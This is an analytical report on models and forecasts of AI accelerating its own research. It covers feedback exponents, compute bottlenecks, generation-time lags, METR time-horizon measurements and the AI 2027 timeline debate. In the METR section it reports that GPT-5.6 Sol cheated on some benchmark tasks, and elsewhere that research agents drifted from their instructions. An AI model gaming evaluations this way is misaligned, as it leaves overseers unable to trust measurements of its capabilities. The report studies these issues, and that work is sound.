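A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. Doubling the software's efficiency would then increase the research effort's effect 2.6-fold, perhaps because better software makes the AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden's median jump, in which 900 times as much labour makes progress only eight times as fast, implies a λ of about 0.31. Keeping r at 1.39 then requires a β of 0.22, and each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a tenfold acceleration would take almost six years. The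 software would also have to become about 500 billion times as efficient, which may be beyond its ceiling.

### Chips, other sciences and money

AI systems could also design better chips, and a richer economy could pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore model several research sectors at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector helps research in the others. In the economic feedback loop, new technology raises output, and part of the extra output finances more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

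A simplified version with only software and chips shows why several sectors matter. In it, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip efficiency. Growth is steady only if the two sectors' returns ratios add up to exactly 1, and it explodes if the sum is higher. If software and chips each had an r of 0.6, growth in either one alone would slow down, but together it would explode because the ratios add up to 1.2.

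Chips may be the stronger part of the feedback. Davidson earlier estimated that the price of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. But a new chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips, whereas a company can copy new software at once.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The economic feedback makes an explosion possible even if the software loop is too weak by itself, but it also makes the timing depend on factories, power stations and investment. This is the loop that Alexander thought the demographic transition had broken, with AI researchers in place of additional people.

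### Does computing power set the pace?

Researchers test ideas in AI by training models, and each test uses computing power. A million AI systems doing this research on today's hardware would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that such systems will have a limited effect on research output until they are better than the best people at predicting which experiments will work.

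To include this in the model, let research effort be L^w C^(1-w), where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, and w is the weight of labour. With C fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^w, so the condition for an explosion becomes wλ/β > 1. Ho and Whitfill set w at about one-third, which lowers their estimate of the returns from 0.96 to about 0.32, and progress fizzles quickly.

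Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs only 1/A as much compute, fixed hardware can run A times as many. Research effort is then A^w × A^(1-w) = A, and the threefold penalty disappears. But if a useful experiment has to be about as large as the best current model, the number of experiments stays the same and the penalty remains.

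OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so small experiments can replace some large ones. Automated researchers might also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale as their hardware grew, which researchers with fixed hardware couldn't do.

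The formula may also overestimate progress, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution, in Nordhaus's sense, of 1 between researchers and computing power. If the true value is lower, hardware would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there were.

Ho and Whitfill propose estimating w with experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Until someone does this, the value of w is largely a guess. Their calculation is a strong argument against assuming that software progress alone will cause an explosion, but a weaker argument against an explosion in practice, because it assumes fixed hardware while companies are still adding computing power very quickly.

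### Tasks that resist automation

The slowest remaining task can also hold back research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones makes the effect of AI depend on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, so AI that is very good at only a few tasks may add little.

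Eth and Davidson reply that people can concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do, so partial automation still speeds up research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough. These replies work if every task is eventually automated. Hard tasks then delay full automation but don't change what follows. If some tasks are never automated, for instance because people insist on checking each new system before it trains the next, the equation dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ-β) never applies. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks.

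### Evidence from narrow fields

Most estimates of r come from fields such as image recognition and chess, where researchers can measure progress on a fixed task. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition measures training efficiency, but the number of AI systems doing research depends on how efficiently trained systems run. Counting human researchers is also a crude way to measure research effort if their average ability changed as the field grew.

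Eth and Davidson answer that r is at least as high for large language models, the type of AI most likely to automate research, in Epoch AI's preliminary work. Their upward adjustment for new abilities is also plausible, since much of the value of recent AI comes from tasks earlier systems couldn't do. But the adjustment replaces a measured quantity with one nobody knows how to measure, and the conclusion that r is above 1 depends partly on this adjustment.

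Even a reliable estimate of r from past data might not hold in the future, because r has to fall as software nears its limit, and it could drop below 1 before full automation begins. But Eth and Davidson see no particular reason for that limit to be just above human ability, since a person learns with far less computation than the largest AI systems use.

### How far the loop has closed

AI systems already do a substantial part of AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Dong reports that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

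The share doubled about every month as it rose from 1% to 26%. At that rate, it would have reached 100% in October. A share cannot grow exponentially for long, and its early growth gives little information about how long the last and hardest tasks will take.

OpenAI also found that in mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day. Li and colleagues caution against using such figures to measure research labour. An agent's working day may not produce as much as a person's, and OpenAI acknowledged that growing computing power had contributed to the increase in activity and that human guidance still mattered.

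AI has advanced further in engineering than in research judgement. In a test published in July 2026, AI agents took two projects to finished papers and did all the engineering without human help, but they made little progress on the research questions, and both papers failed review. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs, handled dead ends badly, lost track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. A second model showed the same failures. Two projects are a small sample, but the agents failed at skills that fully automated research would require.

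The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

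Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complains that almost all information about the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software is only one source of progress, so software improvement must be running two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter equally to software research, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain, which fits, although people are poor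 judges of their own productivity. The tenfold figure also depends partly on an assumption about computing power, so it cannot test the model.

The doubling also does not show that r is above 1, because adding a lot of AI labour speeds up research for a while whatever the value of r. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to check whether each software improvement arrives sooner than the last, after allowing for new hardware and newly automated tasks.

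### From a duration to a calendar date

The 17 months in the central case start at full automation. The equation does not determine when that happens, because it describes only what follows once AI has replaced human researchers. A forecaster has to estimate the starting date separately, and any error in that estimate shifts the final date by the same amount.

In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. Clark thought this would be easier to show with a small model than with a leading one. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI might equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

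If full automation began between January 2027 and November 2028, tenfold faster progress would arrive between June 2028 and April 2030 in the central case. With the slower exponents implied by Davidson and Houlden's median jump, the same starting dates would put it between late 2032 and 2034.

The start is also likely to be gradual. AI already speeds up research while people remain in charge, so software may be improving faster than one doubling every 4.5 months before the 17 months begin. Superhuman AI is also defined by ability rather than speed of progress, so it may not arrive at the same time as tenfold faster progress. AI that matches the best AI researchers might surpass experts in other fields well before the 17 months are over, or it might still lack skills that it can only learn outside a data centre.

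## What delays, chance and uncertain returns do to the predicted date

The forecast of tenfold faster progress within 17 months assumes that better software helps with research as soon as it exists, that improvements arrive smoothly, and that the values of λ and β are known. Ord examined the first assumption in August 2026. Two months later, Li and colleagues relaxed all three in separate calculations. A lag in the feedback loop can remove the blow-up and delay a tenfold acceleration by years. Chance, and uncertainty about the returns ratio r, still allow a blow-up but spread its possible dates over a wide range.

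### Rounds that take time

AI improves in rounds. Researchers, human or artificial, build a better system, which then helps build the next one. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The generation time varies between feedback loops. Rewriting the tools and instructions around an existing model can take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

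The power law dA/dt = kA^a has no generation time, because every gain speeds up progress at once. This is often a harmless simplification. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. Steps of several months are harder to ignore. Ord therefore replaced the differential equation with a rule for rounds:

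A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Here A_n is the level after n rounds, and f gives the gain from the next one. If every round takes three months, ten years contain 40 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after ten years, and the same holds for any other date. A finite-time singularity is therefore impossible if the generation time is fixed, or if it varies but never falls below some positive minimum, however large the gains.

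Growth can still be extremely fast. Starting from A = 1, the equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead lasts one unit and adds A², the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is close to a double exponential. Superexponential growth without a singularity is rare among differential equations, but Ord finds that it is the normal result when rounds have a fixed length.

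Doubling times can therefore keep shrinking without a blow-up. Suppose every round takes a year and contains twice as many doublings as the one before, starting with one. The average doubling time then halves every year, from 12 months to 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, but A is finite at every date. In Solomonoff's loop, by contrast, each doubling is its own round, so the rounds get shorter.

Ord proved that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

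- The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains have an infinite sum, so A eventually passes every level.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, because the total time is finite and the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are very large, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

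A process with a singularity can also grow far more slowly than one without. If both examples start at A = 1, each completes four rounds in about two years. By then, A is about 3 in the first example and has more than 600 digits in the second. The first example reaches its singularity about a century after the start.

Rising monthly growth rates don't signal a blow-up either. Ord's example of growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% even counts against one, because a power law that produced the first two rates would reach infinity before the end of the third month.

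### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink all the way to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI system rewriting its own tools, change only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that change the model take longer, and each probably has some minimum time. If every round improves AI by a constant percentage, growth then passes through four phases:

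1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off along an S-curve.

For example, suppose that each round doubles the efficiency of AI software, that the first round takes six months and that each later one is 20% shorter. All the rounds together take 30 months, so the singularity comes at month 30. Now suppose that no round can take less than half a month. The first 12 doublings happen as before and take 28 months. After that, efficiency doubles twice a month, and by month 30 the software is about 65,000 times as efficient as at the start.

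With a minimum generation time of three months, rounds stop getting shorter much sooner, after the fourth doubling, in month 18. By month 30 the software is only 256 times as efficient. The singularity date is a fair guide to when very fast growth begins in the first case, but a poor one in the second. The two cases differ in their minimum generation time, which the power law leaves out.

Growth at machine speed could still be dangerous even if it did not accelerate further. If AI research stayed at ten times the speed of human research, each year would bring a decade of progress.

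### What a three-month lag does

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to GovAI, which found no direct evidence on how much such slow steps hold back progress. Companies might get around them by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by making training more efficient. Li and colleagues worked out what happens if a fixed lag remains. They let today's research labour depend on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software:

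dA/dt = c A(t)^(1-β) A(t-D)^λ

With B = A^β, this simplifies to

dB/dt = C B(t-D)^r

where c and C are constants. The right-hand side contains only values that are at least D months old. For the next D months it is therefore already settled and finite, so B is finite at the end of them. The argument then repeats for the following D months, and so on for ever. No value of r leads to a blow-up.

If r is above 1, growth is still superexponential. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r every D months. With the central estimate of 1.39 for r and a lag of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Once software reached 1,000 times its starting efficiency, it would reach roughly a million times that starting efficiency 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

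*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) found the same speed limit in a more general model. The model uses the ratio of how strongly better AI boosts research to how quickly further progress gets harder, which equals r in the research equation. With a fixed lag, the growth rate of the self-amplifying part of progress cannot exceed the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the lag. Shortening the lag can raise that limit, but adding research effort cannot.

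A lag also slows the loop from the beginning, whereas Benford's resistive term acted only at very high levels. Suppose software has been doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, and at first continues at the same pace. Under the central exponents, progress becomes ten times as fast after 15 months without a lag, nearly two years with a one-month lag, and about three years with a three-month lag. (GovAI's figure without a lag is 17 months because its calculation allows a full 4.5 months for the first doubling, whereas the smooth equation accelerates during that doubling.)

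If full automation began between January 2027 and November 2028, tenfold faster progress would arrive between early 2030 and late 2031 with the three-month lag. In GovAI's central case, the same starting dates put it between mid-2028 and spring 2030.

These results require the lag to apply to all of the feedback. Li and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover a system with an additional channel that works instantly. Such channels exist, since a company can give a better research tool to all its AI systems as soon as it has one. The disagreement is therefore about how much progress is possible between training runs. The lag matters little if quick improvements can sustain the loop by themselves, but Ord expects them to run out soon, in which case the slower loop would determine the speed of progress. The lag might also shrink as training becomes more efficient, and Ord notes that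 a singularity becomes possible again if the lag falls towards zero fast enough.

### The date as a distribution

Even without a lag, the timing of discoveries is unpredictable. In another version of their model, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, each multiplying software efficiency by a fixed factor. The chance of an improvement in the next day depends on how good the software is, but not on how long researchers have waited. The average wait shrinks as software improves, in proportion to 1/A^(λ-β), as in GovAI's calculation.

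The threshold for a blow-up remains r = 1. If r is above 1, the average waits form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum, so a blow-up is certain and chance affects only its date. If r is 1 or less, the waits don't get shorter on average, and there is never a blow-up. The result holds even if the improvements differ in size, as long as they are all positive and independent of one another. This version has no minimum wait, so it can satisfy Ord's first condition.

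How widely chance spreads the predicted date depends on the size of the improvements. The table gives the time from full automation to the blow-up when software starts out improving at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each improvement | Average, months | 5th to 95th percentile, months | Chance of blow-up within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
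| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When progress consists of many small improvements, lucky and unlucky waits cancel out, and the predicted date stays close to the 16.7 months given by the smooth equation. When it consists of a few large improvements, the date varies much more, because one slow discovery at the start, before AI has sped up the research, is enough to delay all the later ones.

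Nobody knows which row is the most realistic, because AI research produces both small adjustments and occasional breakthroughs, and the modeller has to decide what counts as one improvement. For doublings, the average of 19.0 months matches the blow-up date from GovAI's series of shrinking doubling times. GovAI's date is therefore the middle of a distribution whose 95th percentile is more than three times its lower end.

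In this model, uncertainty about the blow-up date shrinks in calendar time as the date approaches, but not as a proportion of the time left, because after every improvement the process is a faster copy of the original. If each improvement is a doubling, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it has fallen to one month. This uncertainty remains even when a forecaster knows all the parameters exactly.

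Someone who needs 12 months to prepare and wants to be 95% sure of finishing before the blow-up would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins at full automation with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so preparation would have to start before then.

Li and colleagues do not offer any of these dates as forecasts. The size of an improvement is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and training data, and it assumes constant exponents and no setbacks.

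### Why the average wait is infinite

Uncertainty about r affects the date more than chance does. GovAI lists three 90% intervals for r, from three fields of AI research. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, so the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. They kept β at 1.01 and used the smooth equation, without random delays.

The probability that r is above 1, and so that an explosion happens, is then 0.743. When an explosion happens, the median wait after full automation is 17.3 months, close to the result for the central exponents. But 15% of these cases take more than five years and 7.4% take more than ten, and the average wait is infinite.

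Every case with r above 1 reaches the blow-up after a finite time of 6.4/(r-1) months, even though the average time is infinite. That is about 17 months if r is 1.39, more than five years if r is 1.1 and more than 50 years if r is 1.01.

The range of r from 1.005 to 1.01 is half as wide as the range from 1.01 to 1.02, so r is about half as likely to fall in it, but the waits there are twice as long. Both ranges therefore add the same amount to the average. The range from 1.0025 to 1.005 adds that amount again, as does each range after it, half as wide as the last and closer to 1. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

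This result depends on values of r so close to 1 that the model's blow-up lies centuries away. It is unreasonable to expect r to stay constant for that long, so an average that depends on it is useless for planning, and the percentages are more informative. If we also count the 26% of cases with no blow-up, the model gives a 50% chance of a blow-up within about 27 months of full automation and a 63% chance within five years.

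Even these figures depend heavily on the choice of field. The same method gives explosion probabilities of 51% and 97% for GovAI's other two intervals for r, which are 0.380 to 2.708 and 1.069 to 3.212. GovAI adds that researchers have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, but now use them to predict far faster growth.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

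If past data cannot settle whether r is above 1, watching progress after full automation might. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish steady exponential growth, with r equal to 1, from acceleration at the rate the central exponents imply, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The table shows the situation when the observer decides, if progress really is accelerating.

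| Each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time since the start, months | Progress faster by a factor of | Time left, 5th to 95th percentile, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 89 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If software improves in doublings, the observer has to wait until progress is already 11 times as fast as at the start, and then probably has less than three months left. Smaller improvements give earlier warning because they supply many more data points, but the observer needs more of them because each speeds up progress less. In the limit of small improvements, cutting the acceleration per improvement to an eighth multiplies the number needed by four.

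The first few improvements are almost useless for telling the two cases apart, because the expected waits are still nearly the same in both. The evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements, so most of it comes late in the record.

Li and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. Their observer knows the initial pace and the exact acceleration to look for, sees every improvement as it arrives and makes a single decision at the end. Someone who tested the data after every improvement would raise more false alarms. Not knowing the initial pace would probably increase the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

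Real improvements are also difficult to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal AI model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. An observer who counted every manuscript as a discovery would have included three that were not. Most discoveries inside AI companies also never become public, so outside observers cannot count them.

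The calculation leaves out information that could help, because its observer sees only when improvements arrive. Burtsev argues that growth rates alone are the wrong evidence, because extra computing power can make progress fast without a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining can look like ordinary acceleration. Burtsev would instead measure how much each gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, and how much of that gain reaches the next system.

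Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows. A company can time a training run much more easily than it can estimate r. If generation times stopped shrinking at two or three months, a singularity date calculated without a lag would no longer be a reasonable forecast, even if r were well above 1.

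## Forecasts from measured AI progress

The software feedback model begins when AI takes over AI research, but it doesn't predict when that will happen. To estimate the date, forecasters have used measurements of what AI systems can already do. Like Kurzweil and Moravec, they have to choose between extending a curve and writing an equation in which better AI speeds up the next improvement.

### METR's time horizon

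The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. When an AI system with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. A much harder one took eight hours and involved making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI system about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

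p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes people a time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

In March 2025 the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

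Succeeding half the time is a low standard. At an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only 15 minutes. Success also varies between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks need little background knowledge, which makes the horizon look longer than it would in an ordinary job. On five problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer work, a one-month horizon would correspond to one to four days of work by an experienced employee.

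### The readings up to 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the earlier estimates using an enlarged collection of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 197 days, but it was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of this speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

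| System | Date | Horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

The first four rows predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting. The last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

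METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, because only a handful of its tasks take people that long. People have timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR uses estimates for the others. The choice of fitting method also matters more for long horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the method lower the recent horizons for 50% success and often raise those for 80%.

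The reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less reliable, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thought METR might not be able to tell whether the next systems' horizons exceed 200 hours.

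Despite these problems, the data show faster growth since March 2025 than the original fit predicted. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling every 212 days gives a horizon of 3.7 hours for April 2026, which is less than a quarter of the measured horizon for Mythos Preview and below the lower end of its interval. Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were also too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which looked too low by February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours.

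The readings also count against the S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted, with its inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of two to four hours, so a curve that passes close to those points should level off at about eight hours or less.

It is harder to say whether growth is accelerating smoothly or sped up once. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. On that view, the record is a broken exponential, like the one that may explain Kurzweil's price data. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better, but its data ended in March 2025, before most of the speed-up.

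### A month-long task on two curves

These interpretations differ little over the next few doublings but enormously after that. From a starting point of 16 hours in early April 2026, reaching month-long tasks (167 hours) requires a horizon 10.4 times as long, or 3.38 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant at 131 days, they take 443 days, until late June 2027.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that they last 131 days, 118, 106, 95 and so on. Then n doublings take

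131 × (1 - 0.9^n)/(1 - 0.9) = 1,310 × (1 - 0.9^n) days

At this rate, 3.38 doublings take 393 days, which gives early May 2027. As the number of doublings n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1,310 days and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. The horizon again follows the power law, with a growth exponent of 1.15.

| Length of task in human working time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
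| --- | --- | --- |
| One month (167 hours) | June 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | February 2028 |
| 100 years | February 2031 | December 2028 |
| One million years | November 2035 | August 2029 |
| Infinite | never | November 2029 |

The date when AI can complete a month-long task depends far more on the doubling time than on the shape of the curve. A constant doubling time of 89 days gives February 2027, and one of 197 days gives February 2028. The shape matters more for a threshold of many working years. Measurements can't yet show which curve is right, because the curves give horizons of 58 and 61 hours for early December 2026, both far above what METR can measure reliably.

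### AI 2027 and the argument about its curve

The choice of curve was central to a dispute about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group, and the forecaster Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario reaches human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028.

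The supporting research included a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length that a superhuman coder seemed to require. The model assigned some probability to exponential growth and some to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. It also included AI speeding up research along the way.

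In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast. Under the superexponential option, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the AI's starting capability. With the figures used above, a system that could manage only 16-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day in November 2029 as one that could manage 16-hour tasks. The 16-second system would reach month-long tasks in 2.9 years, compared with 5.5 years at a constant doubling time. Titotal also objected that the modellers had given little justification for this curve, and that other curves fitted the past equally well but led to very different dates.

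The modellers corrected some errors in reply but defended the superexponential option. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also argued, as Kwa and colleagues do in their paper, that an AI able to do everything human experts can do must have an infinite horizon. If an AI succeeds at least half the time at every task experts can do, however long, its success rate doesn't drop below half at any length. So if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential.

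That argument is sound, but it shows only that the horizon becomes infinite when general human-level AI arrives, not when that will be. It also doesn't support the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. From the same starting point, a 5% reduction would give an infinite horizon in June 2033, and a 15% reduction would give one in August 2028.

The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have left things out. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for treating 2027 as a confident prediction and comparing it with later medians. The scenario's dates were a mode, the single most likely outcome. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls later than its mode, so quoting first the mode and then the median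 can look like a change of mind.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues released a replacement on 31 December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages: automating coding, automating "research taste", and an intelligence explosion. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results.

The main variable is effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. As it rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks. The model combines the work of AI agents and human programmers into total coding labour. More coding labour lets researchers run more experiments, and better research taste makes each experiment more useful. The results improve the software, with diminishing returns of the kind r measures, and better software raises effective compute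 again. The model treats growth in computing hardware and in the human workforce as inputs from outside this loop.

The forecasts use several thresholds:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI also surpasses people at AI research.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

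TED-AI is the closest of these to superhuman AI, though it only has to match the best experts.

Titotal's objection still applied to the first version of this model, which used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The estimate depended on an assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this setting alone, one of 33 in the model, could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has eight settings and does not use time horizons in this way.

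### How the dates moved during 2026

When the model came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both forecasters' TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, Lifland's to 2033.

Much of the change came from METR's revised data and the measurements of new systems. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

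In August, AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the trend. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

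A simple version of the uplift method assumes that U - 1 grows exponentially, where U is the uplift and equals 1 when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for U - 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. U - 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

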